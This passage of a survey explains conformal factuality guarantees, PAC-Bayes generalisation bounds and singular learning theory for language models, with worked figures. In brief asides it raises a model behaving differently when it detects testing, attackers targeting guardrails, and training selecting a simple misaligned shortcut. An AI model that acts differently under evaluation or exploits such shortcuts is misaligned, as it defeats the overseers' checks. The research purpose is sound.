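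Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each prompt separately, but this is impossible in general without assumptions about the distribution of prompts. A guarantee for chosen groups is possible, most simply by calibrating each group separately, which requires enough labelled cases from every group.

In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) instead let the threshold vary with features of the prompt, such as its estimated difficulty. They fit a curve through the calibration scores and a hypothetical score for the new prompt, and derive the new prompt's threshold from that curve. The guarantee also holds for averages that give more weight to prompts with certain features.

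The table compares this with a single threshold. Coverage here means that the set contains at least one correct answer. The groups are ten difficulty levels for the synthetic data, five difficulty levels for GSM8K, and two groups of questions for TriviaQA.

| Data | Target | Single threshold: overall | Single threshold: worst group | Varying threshold: overall | Varying threshold: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
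| Synthetic | 90% | 90.2% | 57.4% | 90.3% | 88.7% |
| TriviaQA | 75% | 74.9% | 56.7% | 75.3% | 74.6% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 95.2% | 88.8% |

The figures for TriviaQA and GSM8K come from a version with a safety margin, which is meant to make the overall coverage hold for most calibration sets, not just on average over them. On TriviaQA, the answer sets grew from an average of 1.08 answers to 1.32. A version that shortens the answer sets covered 72.7% of the questions, which is below the target.

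Most of the improvement on these two datasets comes from letting the threshold vary. A varying threshold without the conformal correction already covered 74.0% of the worst TriviaQA group. On GSM8K, even the corrected method left the hardest group six points below the target. The method also can't protect a group that its features don't describe. If no feature records the customer's language, the Polish customers may be no better off.

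### Labels made by another model

Calibration requires someone to judge which answers are correct. This is slow, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. The guarantee then limits how often that model would find an error.

Random mistakes in the calibration labels do little damage to the guarantee. *SCOPE* (2026), which certifies a model's judgements of which of two answers is better, tested this by randomly flipping up to 20% of the labels. The true error rate stayed below the 10% target and fell as a result of the flips. Most accepted judgements are right, so random flips mainly make correct judgements look wrong, which makes the threshold stricter. The system therefore accepts fewer cases, and at 20% noise it often accepted almost none.

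Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If the labelling model misses a third of all false answers and makes no other mistakes, a certified error rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 15%. The two models may well make the same mistakes, especially if they were trained on similar text. C-SafeGen has a similar problem because its guardrail both steers the answers and measures their risk. Text that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe passes the check and also counts as safe in the bound.

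*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It combines several judging models, corrects their probabilities against known labels, and then applies the conformal step to separate labelled data. People must still supply reliable labels for that last step, but fewer may be enough.

### Answers with little left in them

An empty answer contains no false claims, so conformal factuality counts it as correct. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters the claims that models make about images, likewise assigns zero loss to an answer when all its claims have been removed. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how much useful content remains after filtering when models answer from reference documents. At strict targets, every scoring method tested deleted many true claims, and answers often became empty or uninformative.

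They also recommend reporting how many answers keep at least one claim, and how many keep enough information to answer the question. Better confidence scores help, and don't require a large model. A text classifier with 184 million parameters did about as well as the language model gpt-oss-20b and, according to their table, used about 3% of the computation.

Deletion can also leave a text that doesn't flow, and a language model that then rewrites the text may add new false claims after the check. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out this risk and proposes a method that avoids it by conditioning the model on producing a complete answer in a high-confidence region.

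### Shifted questions and adaptive users

Exchangeability fails if new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases. When Chen and colleagues calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and tested on claims by Qwen3-4B, factuality could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Factuality also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought factuality back to the target but left many more answers empty.

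*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) covers eight small models and finds that changing the temperature or numerical precision after calibration can cause a shift that invalidates the guarantee, even with the same model and questions. Recalibrating after every such change fixes this. A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave differently during calibration, which would be much harder to correct.

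Another remedy is to withhold answers to unfamiliar questions. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a system that translates instructions into formal logic, measures how far each new instruction is from known ones and refers unusual instructions to a person. It limits how often it refers ordinary instructions, but no test on a finite sample can detect every distribution shift.

The threshold can also change during use. *Adaptive conformal inference* makes it stricter after errors and more lenient otherwise. When Kotte simulated gradual changes in the data, a fixed threshold missed the error target in 15 of 25 cases, and an adaptive threshold missed it in 1. But when Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, both missed it in 14 of 16 cases. Kotte's printed formula moves the threshold the wrong way, releasing more answers after errors. If the software did the same, these tests are weak evidence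 about adaptive methods.

Kotte's impossibility result doesn't depend on those tests. If the system learns whether an answer was right only when it releases the answer, and the questions may change in any way, no procedure that ever releases an answer can guarantee the error target at all times. Roughly, while the system withholds answers, it gets no evidence about when it is safe to release them again, so the questions can change just before it resumes.

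A monitor that also receives feedback on whether the withheld answers were right can avoid this problem. On the same 16 transfers, such a monitor never missed the target, and on easier data it released between 65% and 97% of the answers. It needs an automatic checker or a person to judge every answer, including the withheld ones. This is practical for code with tests, but expensive for legal advice.

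Attackers are the hardest case, because they change their prompts in response to the system. If one harmful request in a thousand succeeds during calibration, an attacker who finds it can send it a thousand times. The attacks used to test C-SafeGen were optimised against the language model alone, so the tests don't show how well it works against an attacker who also targets the guardrail.

*Conformal decision theory* makes no assumption about where cases come from. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses it to keep the long-run average risk of an AI system's actions below a target by adjusting the system's caution as losses occur. But a 1% limit over a million requests allows 10,000 failures, and an attacker could cause many of them in the first hour.

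## PAC-Bayes bounds on generalisation

Conformal methods start from a finished model, whereas learning theory studies the training, and in particular how much worse a model can do on new text than on the text it learned from. This difference is the *generalisation gap*, which would be large for a model that had only memorised its training text.

Developers usually measure a language model's performance by its *log loss*, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of three. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so any bound above 15.6 is vacuous for a model with a vocabulary of that size.

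### The compression bound

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a model chosen in advance has an average loss on a sample far below its true average. The inequality does not apply directly to a trained model, because training selects the model for its low loss on that sample, and among enough candidates some will have a low loss by chance.

The solution is to prove a bound for all candidates at once, with a wider margin for models that take longer to describe. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, use this form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, every model h satisfies

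true loss ≤ training loss + Δ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

Here m is the number of independent training examples, and Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss. P(h) is the weight given to model h before anyone looks at the data, and the weights add up to at most 1.

The proof assigns each model h a share δP(h) of the permitted failure probability δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the gap for a single model exceeds t with probability at most exp(−2mt²/Δ²). Setting this equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives the margin in the formula. The shares add up to at most δ, so the probability that any model exceeds its margin is at most δ.

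The usual prior P gives more weight to models with short descriptions. If a model h compresses to C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, and the second term is negligible when C is large. The number of parameters matters only through its effect on C. The compression scheme has to be independent of the training data, since otherwise one could give the trained model a one-bit code.

Suppose a model compresses to 8 billion bits, or one gigabyte, and its training text consists of 100 million independent documents. The square root is then

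√( 8 × 10⁹ × 0.693 / (2 × 10⁸) ) ≈ 5.3

This bound is vacuous for an error rate, which ranges from 0 to 1. If we could replace the documents with a trillion independent tokens, the factor would be about 0.05, and the true error rate would be at most about five percentage points above the training error.

Log loss needs one more step because its range is infinite. A model may give almost no probability to a token that then appears. Lotfi and colleagues mix a little uniform guessing into every prediction, which they call *prediction smoothing*. With 10% uniform guessing over 50,000 tokens, the loss has a range of 18.8 bits, and no token's loss rises by more than 0.15 bits. The margin is then about one bit (0.053 × 18.8) for a trillion tokens and 99 bits for 100 million documents.

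### The PAC-Bayes theorem

PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester helped to found in the late 1990s, extends this argument from single models to distributions over models. The *prior* P is a distribution chosen before seeing the data. The *posterior* Q is any distribution chosen afterwards, and it doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

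true loss ≤ training loss + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / (2n) )

where both losses are averages over models drawn from Q. This is a slightly looser version of the theorem that Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use. Their version has a smaller margin when the training error is low. With no training errors at all, the bound is roughly the expression under the square root, without the root and without the 2 in front of n.

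If Q puts all its weight on one model, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(h)), and the result is the compression bound again, apart from a small logarithmic term. If Q is spread evenly over 1,000 models with that same prior weight, the KL term falls by ln 1,000, or 6.9, which is like saving ten bits of description. A large region of good models takes less precision to specify than a single point. (Singular learning theory has its own measure of complexity, the learning coefficient.)

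If Q is spread over many models, the guarantee covers only the average over models drawn at random from Q, but a company normally runs just one. Lamb and colleagues therefore use a single model.

### From documents to tokens

Tokens in a text depend on one another. For example, "York" often follows "New", and a thousand tokens from one web page are weaker evidence than a thousand from separate pages. In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues therefore counted each document as one example, which made the number of examples, m, much smaller.

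"Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models" reports bounds for GPT-2-type models with 124 million parameters, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about nine billion tokens. An ordinary model had a loss of 4.35 bits per token on held-out text, but its bound was 70.76 bits. To shorten the model's description, the researchers kept the random starting weights and trained only a small set of numbers, which fixed random matrices converted into changes to the weights. This gave a bound of 12.12 bits, below the 15.62 for random guessing, and so the first non-vacuous bound for a large language model. Four larger models, with up to 849 million parameters, had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits.

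But the compression had ruined the model. The 124-million-parameter version had a held-out loss of 10.53 bits, and it often wrote ungrammatical text.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead. At each position, the method subtracts the actual loss from the loss expected given the preceding text. This difference averages zero whatever the preceding text was. The running total is therefore a *martingale*, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game where the stakes may change after every round. Azuma's inequality bounds such totals in the same way as Hoeffding's inequality bounds sums of independent terms, so the compression bound keeps its form, with m now the number of tokens.

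However, the left side of the bound becomes the average loss over the contexts in the training text, with a new next token drawn for each. If the training text contains "Your parcel left on Monday", the bound allows for "Tuesday" following "Your parcel left on", but it doesn't cover a customer who opens with words that aren't in the training text.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity is still informative, because most contexts allow many continuations and memorising one of them isn't enough. Across four sizes of GPT-2, an estimate of it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. This is fairly weak evidence, since larger models tend to do better on almost any measure.

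Counting tokens allowed much larger descriptions, so they could use published models and merely round the weights to a few bits each (*quantisation*). These are some of their bounds:

| Model | Text | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | OpenWebText, 9 billion tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | OpenWebText | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Amber, 1.2 trillion tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
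| LLaMA2, 13 billion | Amber | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | Amber | 6.39 | 14.97 |

A bound of 4.28 bits means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the actual next tokens is at least 1 in 19. Of the three LLaMA2 models, the largest predicts text best but has the worst bound. At two bits per parameter, its description takes about 140 billion bits, which makes the square-root term in its bound 0.20. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that term is 0.06.

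Lotfi and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for tables of how often each token follows the ones before it, to check that the bounds reflect more than simple word statistics. The best table used one preceding token and had a bound of 10.5 bits on OpenWebText. The table for four preceding tokens was so large that its bound was 22.4 bits, which is vacuous.

The versions of LLaMA2 trained for conversation had worse bounds than the originals. They are presumably better assistants, but the bound measures how well a model predicts ordinary text.

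### Models that grow with their data

The table compares models of different sizes on the same text, but developers with more computing power usually increase both the model's size and the amount of training text. For a fixed amount of computation, training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained in this proportion.

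They proved a new martingale inequality that takes account of how much the loss varies. When the variation is small, the main part of the margin is proportional to the complexity instead of to its square root. The complexity per token is

(parameters / tokens) × (bits per parameter) × ln 2

With 20 tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, the complexity is about 0.1. In the paper's example, the loss from random guessing among 50,000 tokens, multiplied by the complexity, adds about 1.8 bits to the gap. Smoothing adds 0.7, quantisation 0.14 and the variation in the loss 0.05, for a total of about 2.6 bits. Adding a typical training loss of 2.9 bits gives a bound of 5.5 bits. With the older square-root formula, the complexity term alone would be about 3.7 bits.

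Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, a family of open models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They tested sizes from 70 million parameters upwards but left out the largest model, with 12 billion, because it didn't quantise properly. The bound improved as the models grew. The complexity and smoothing terms stayed the same, so the improvement came from a lower training loss, less variation and a smaller loss from quantisation.

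There is also an argument that the complexity itself should fall. Suppose two people have identical untrained models, and one sends the other the training text, token by token. Both models train on each token as it arrives. The message takes as many bits as the total loss along the way, and at the end the receiver has both the text and the trained model. Subtracting the bits needed to send the text using the finished model leaves an estimate of the information in the model.

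For the Pythia models, this estimate of the model's information grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so the information per training token fell. At the sizes tested, the resulting bounds were worse than those from quantisation. By extrapolation, the new estimate would become smaller than the one from quantisation at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. One of the two quantities in the subtraction is an estimate, so this part is evidence for a trend and not a strict proof. It also does not explain why the models absorb so little information per token.

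### Guarantees for fine-tuned models

A company that adapts a published model can get a much tighter bound, because it only has to describe its changes to the model. The base model counts as part of the decoding program, provided it doesn't depend on the company's data.

Lamb and colleagues used this to certify *judges*, models that label other models' answers safe or unsafe. They adapted five judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The usual method, LoRA, adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. On BeaverTails, their largest dataset, encoding LoRA's changes took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. Their version, LoRA-GT, can train as little as one number per layer. With two bits per number and a shared 16-bit scale, the changes to a 32-layer model then take 80 bits.

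A description this short gives a KL term of about 63. At 95% confidence, the simple formula above then gives a margin of 21 percentage points for the smallest dataset, which has 792 examples, and 1.1 points for BeaverTails, which has 300,567. Even the shortest LoRA description would give a margin of 96 points on BeaverTails.

On that dataset, LoRA-GT's certified error was between 16.9% and 22.6%, depending on the judge, while all the LoRA bounds were vacuous. However, LoRA's test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower than LoRA-GT's, so choosing a model for its certificate can mean choosing a less accurate judge.

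An ordinary test set may also give a tighter guarantee. If half of the 792 examples were kept out of training, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 6 percentage points for the finished judge. The PAC-Bayes bound lets all the examples be used for both training and certification. It also shows that the length of the changes affected the tightness of the guarantee more than the size of the base model did. But the datasets are public, and the proof would not apply if a base model had already trained on them.

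Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound how often a model solves a task, which is closer to what users want than next-token loss. In this kind of training, a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the proof must also account for random sampling. Zhu and colleagues add Gumbel noise to the score of every possible token and choose the token with the highest result, which is equivalent to ordinary sampling. Each answer then depends only on the prompt, the noise and the weights, so the compression argument works as before.

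Their training procedure has three steps:

1. Train a teacher with LoRA, without worrying about its size.
2. Train a much smaller set of changes, the student, to imitate the teacher on the student's own answers.
3. Round each of the student's trained numbers to one of five values.

This works because the theorem depends only on the final model and not on how anyone found it. The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, with four billion parameters. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the students kept 84% to 97% of the teachers' accuracy, with descriptions on average 14,796 times shorter. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's.

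Using more training problems shrinks the margin. A 7,000-bit description has a margin of about 7 points with 450,000 problems and about 3 points with 2.5 million. The guarantee covers only new problems from the same source, and Zhu and colleagues haven't shown that such short descriptions work for much larger models.

### Tasks that the prompt doesn't identify

A model can have a small generalisation gap and still have a high loss, if its loss is also high on the training data. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) analyses a source of loss that more data can't remove. A user has a task in mind and writes a prompt, which the system may shorten or rewrite. The part of the model that does the task receives only the resulting prompt.

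Suppose there are K equally likely tasks, different enough that treating any two of them alike costs an average loss of at least s. If what reaches the model contains at most B bits of information about which task the user meant, then

average loss ≥ s × (1 − (B + 1) / log₂ K)

For 1,024 tasks and 5 bits, the loss is at least 0.4s. Five bits have only 32 possible values, so the model must often confuse one task with another.

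In one example, a patient reports pain on a ten-point scale, but the right treatment depends on the exact severity, which is a number between 0 and 1. Each report covers a range of 0.1. The best response is to assume the middle of that range, and no amount of training data will reveal where in the range the severity lies.

Safety rules can have a similar effect. Suppose a case is urgent with probability 0.8, but a rule stops the model from outputting a probability above 0.5. The KL divergence between the correct prediction and the best permitted one is 0.19, even if the model has learned the correct probability. Mguni and colleagues' PAC-Bayes bounds separate these permanent losses from the sampling error, which shrinks with more data.

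Prompting alone can't make a language model a universal problem solver for the task families in the theorem, but the amount of information a prompt can carry is rarely the limit. A 50-token prompt with a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry up to 860 bits, enough to distinguish far more than 1,024 tasks. The theorem matters more when users leave out information. A customer who writes only "It's broken" may want a refund, a repair or a replacement, and the shop's assistant can ask which.

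### Why a low average can hide rare harm

Most of these results bound the average next-token loss on text from the same source as the training data. Rare failures, however serious, barely affect this average.

Suppose the online shop's model has a fault that makes it start to write out another customer's address in one context in a million. With 10% smoothing, the loss on the sensible next token is at most 18.9 bits, so the fault raises the average loss by at most 0.000019 bits. The margin for a gigabyte model and a trillion tokens was about one bit, some 50,000 times as much, so the fault barely changes the bound. Yet if the assistant writes 100,000 answers a day of 50 tokens each, it processes five million contexts and leaks about five addresses a day.

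Bounds on a judge's error rate have the same weakness. If one answer in a thousand is dangerous, a judge that calls every answer safe has an error rate of 0.1%, far below any error rate Lamb and colleagues certified.

If the loss is 1 for a serious failure and 0 otherwise, the theorem bounds the rate of serious failures. But a busy service needs a rate of around one in a billion. Proving that rate with the theorem takes about 80 billion labelled cases, even with an 80-bit description and no failures in the sample, and more than five billion billion for a gigabyte model trained from scratch. Testing a finished model on fresh cases takes only about three billion.

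## Singular learning theory and which solution training selects

Several solutions may fit the training text equally well but behave differently on other inputs, and a PAC-Bayes bound does not determine which one training will find.

Suppose the online shop trains a model to decide refund requests. In the training examples, every valid request happens to include an order number and no invalid request does. The model could learn the shop's terms, or it could learn to approve anything with an order number. Both solutions have the same training loss, but customers can easily exploit the second.

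Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than two decades, addresses which solution training selects. Its theorems describe an idealised Bayesian learner with a very large amount of data. Applying them to real models requires a further assumption that nobody has proved.

### Many settings for one function

A tiny network might multiply its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If the right answer is six times the input, a = 2 and b = 3 works, and so does any other pair whose product is 6, such as a = 1 and b = 6. The best settings form a curve instead of a single point. Large networks have far more of this redundancy. For example, swapping two units in a layer along with all their connections changes the weights but not the output.

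A statistical model is *regular* if different settings always give different predictions and moving the settings in any direction changes the predictions at a nonzero rate. The second condition means that the model's Fisher information matrix, which measures those rates, is positive definite. All other models, including neural networks, are *singular*.

Classical statistics mostly assumes regular models, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl around the best setting and each parameter adds the same amount to the model's complexity. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models, therefore uses a penalty of (d/2) ln n for d parameters and n samples. In the tiny network, the loss doesn't rise along the curve, so a penalty for two full parameters is too large. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) notes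 that neither this criterion nor the similar Akaike criterion applies directly to such models.

### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's theory replaces the parameter count with a measure of volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of all settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that matters much less than λ. The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so there are many nearly optimal settings. Here are three losses with two parameters each:

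| Loss | Shape | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | A round bowl | 1 |
| (w₁ + w₂)² | A straight valley | 1/2 |
| w₁² × w₂⁴ | Two valleys that cross, one of them very flat | 1/4 |

Halving ε cuts the area of nearly optimal settings by half in the bowl, but by only about 16% in the last case. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting when the permitted error is halved. For a regular model λ is d/2, and for a singular one it can be far lower. In networks that only multiply by a series of matrices, λ tends to fall as layers are added, even though the number of parameters rises.

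*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out that a large network has many minima and that training rarely finds the best one. Lau and colleagues therefore define a *local* learning coefficient, which is calculated from only the settings in a small ball around one minimum. According to *Almost Bayesian* (2025), enlarging the ball can lower λ but never raise it, because a region's λ is the lowest λ of any point in it.

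A low λ doesn't always mean a function that people would call simple. Joar Skalse raised this objection in 2023, and Lau and colleagues respond with an example of their own. A model with one weight w outputs

w⁸ × f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) × f₂(x)

where f₁ returns its input unchanged and f₂ looks up the answer in a random table. At w = 1 the model computes f₁, with λ = 1/2. At w = 0 it computes f₂, with λ = 1/16, because w⁸ stays close to zero over a wide range of w. By this measure, the random table is the simpler solution. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived and suspect that the weights of a real network work more like a program's source code, in which case λ might match the ordinary idea of simplicity. That is still a guess.

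### When the worse fit wins

A Bayesian learner gives each setting of the weights a probability, the *posterior*, which is proportional to the setting's initial probability times e^(−n × loss), where n is the number of samples. A region whose lowest loss is slightly higher than another's can therefore have the larger total probability if it contains many more low-loss settings.

The size of this effect follows from the volume law. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n count for almost nothing, so the volume that matters is roughly V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). The whole region has a probability proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), where L is its lowest loss. Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's formula for the *free energy*:

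F ≈ nL + λ ln n

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 20, while solution B has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 100.

| Samples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,184 | 5,821 | A |
| 91,400 | 45,928 | 45,928 | About equal |
| 1,000,000 | 500,276 | 491,382 | B |

B fits the data better from the start, but its advantage of 0.01 per sample takes about 91,000 samples to outweigh its extra complexity. The odds then change abruptly, from about 33 to 1 in favour of A at 91,000 samples to about 280 to 1 in favour of B at 92,000. Such a switch is called a *phase transition*. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which would move the exact point.

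Watanabe also showed that the Bayesian learner's average loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by about λ/n, where n is the number of samples. For B with a million samples, the excess is about 0.0001. Unlike a PAC-Bayes bound, this result holds only in the limit of large n, so it gives no guarantee for a particular number of samples.

### The argument about alignment

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to human values. Let A be a simple but misaligned solution and B the complex, aligned one. Even if the training data are good enough that B has the lowest loss, a Bayesian learner with too few samples will end up with A.

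More data eventually solves that problem unless the two solutions have equal loss, in which case the odds depend only on λ. If λ is 20 for one solution and 100 for the other, the odds after a million samples are 10⁴⁸⁰ to 1 in favor of the simpler one, and they increase with every further sample. The developers' intentions are not part of the formula, so if approving every request with an order number has a lower λ than applying the shop's terms, training will select the order-number rule.

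Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect shortcuts like this to be common, because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. They also worry that a model may learn strategies from real-world data that are useful for almost any goal. They want researchers to work out how training data shape a model's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations, because testing can't distinguish two solutions that behave identically on every test.

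They discuss two opposing views. The first is that trial and error has been enough so far and may continue to be. They reply that engineers also built steam engines by trial and error, until higher pressures led to fatal accidents and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The second is that networks are too complicated to understand, so effort should go into guardrails and policy. In response, they point to the interpretable structure researchers have already found in large models, but concede that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

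The free-energy formula supports only part of this argument. It proves that a misaligned solution can be favoured over an aligned one, but how likely that is depends on the λ of each solution, and nobody has calculated λ for human values or for a shortcut in a large model. A preference for simplicity can also favour the aligned solution, since a general rule may have a lower λ than a list of memorised cases.

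### Estimating λ in a trained network

Mathematicians know the exact λ for only a few kinds of network. Kurumadani derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer. These match the known values when the network has a single input, but can be too high when it has more. For larger networks, researchers use the estimator that Lau and colleagues developed:

1. Start from the trained weights w*.
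2. Change all the weights slightly, over and over. Each change combines a step that lowers the loss on some data, random noise, and a pull back towards w*.
3. Wait until the loss levels off, then average it over many steps.
4. Calculate λ̂ = nβ × (average loss − loss at w*).

The number β sets how strongly the steps favour low loss over random movement, and its recommended value in the theory is 1/ln n. In a direction where the loss rises quadratically, the noise adds an average of 1/(2nβ) to the loss, so the direction adds 1/2 to the estimate. A direction where the loss rises as the fourth power of distance adds 1/4, and one with no effect on the loss adds nothing. If the steps reach weights with lower loss than w*, the estimate may be negative.

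Lau and colleagues tested these estimates on more than 500 randomly built deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by matrices and for which an exact formula gives the correct value. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters.

No such check is possible for language models, and the estimates for them look wrong. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, obtained values in the hundreds for Pythia models with millions to billions of parameters, which they describe as unrealistic. They couldn't use the recommended β because the estimates became unstable, and changing β changes the result. They therefore compare only training stages of the same model, with the same settings throughout. A single estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about three and a half hours on an H200 GPU.

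They looked for independent evidence in compression. If a solution has many nearly optimal settings around it, one can round its weights coarsely without much harm. For a permitted increase ε in the loss, their argument gives

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

Researchers rounded the weights of Pythia models at different stages of training and measured how coarse the rounding could be before the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large part of training, this limit was linearly related to the estimated λ, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect line).

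This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities rise during training, and plotting the rounding result against the training step gave similar curves. The formula's absolute values also can't be right, because with λ = 500, 6.9 billion weights and ε = 0.001, it gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight. The experiment supports using the estimates to order the stages of training, but not to measure λ itself.

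*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume differently, and criticises the pull towards w* as ad hoc and the estimator as slow. Its method measures how much the model's predictions change instead of how much the loss rises, so it also works far from a minimum and needs few samples.

### Stages in training

If training resembles Bayesian learning on a growing dataset, a model should pass through phase transitions in which its loss falls and its λ rises. In 2023, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues saw loss fall and λ rise in steps in a toy network, during both Bayesian learning and ordinary training.

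Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimated λ during the training of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One had two layers and about three million parameters, and trained for 50,000 steps. As Kurumadani summarises the results, changes in λ marked stages of development, many of which coincided with changes in the model's internal computation and its behaviour. According to Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, such models first learn pairs of adjacent tokens, then longer phrases, then more complex patterns such as matching nested brackets.

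In 2025, Liam Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. The models first approached a general method, with a lower estimated λ, and later converged on a memorised solution with a higher one. The free-energy formula predicts this order. In this case the simpler solution was also the one that worked on new problems, and further training made the models worse at them.

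### Choosing data to choose the solution

If data determine which solution wins, developers might choose the data to favour the solution they want. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, do this by measuring *susceptibilities*, which are the amounts by which measures of a model's structure change when the training data contain slightly more of one kind of example. If the matrix χ holds the susceptibilities, a small change dh in the data changes the structure by

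dμ = χ dh

They use a generalised inverse of χ to find the smallest change in the data that would produce a desired change dμ.

In one experiment, Wang and Murfet used a three-million-parameter transformer like Hoogland's. Such models develop an *induction circuit*, which predicts that a phrase will continue as it did before. After "the cat … the", it predicts "cat". Wang and Murfet identified the tokens most closely tied to this circuit, then trained new models with those tokens given zero, normal, double or quadruple weight, using four models for each weight. The circuit hardly formed when the tokens had zero weight, and it formed earlier when they had extra weight. But even without the theory, one would expect a model to be bad at repetition if training skips the repeated phrases.

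In the other, more informative experiment, models had to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so checking the nesting and just counting the brackets both fit the data perfectly. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because a model that checks the nesting gets nearly all of them right and one that counts gets nearly all of them wrong.

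Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models that covered both rules, and looked for examples that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of either kind and spend most of their length with more closing than opening brackets. Both rules reject all these strings, so adding them to the training data gives no direct evidence about which rule is right. For each version of the data, they trained 100 models:

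| Added strings | Aim | Measured effect on λ | Average accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 31.0% |
| Almost nested | Raise λ for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.4% |
| Almost equal | Raise λ for counting | Fell for both, most for nesting | 49.7% |

All 100 models learned to count when trained with almost nested strings, and more models learned to check the nesting when trained with almost equal strings, but the second result did not happen for the intended reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for their equation, which assumes small ones. In both cases, the models moved towards the rule whose λ had fallen relative to the other's. This is good evidence that λ affects what ordinary training selects, at least in small models.

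The method is harder to apply to an unknown shortcut, because it needs models that already follow each rule. If the shop knows about the order-number trick, it can simply add invalid requests that contain order numbers. Susceptibilities also take a lot of computation, and Wang and Murfet say the connection between susceptibilities and safety needs more study.

### A comparison with a known circuit

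*Mechanistic interpretability* explains a network by finding the parts that carry out a computation and testing them, for instance by switching them off. The weights of a more important part should be harder to change without harm. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) present what they call the first test of this prediction in a pretrained language model.

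The researchers used Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and a task in which the model must supply the right closing bracket in nested strings with four kinds of bracket. By switching components off and on, they found that 26 of the model's 144 components carry out the task in five stages. Removing the information about open brackets from the relevant components lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same amount of random information hardly changed it. They then measured the geometry of the loss around all 144 components at 154 points in training.

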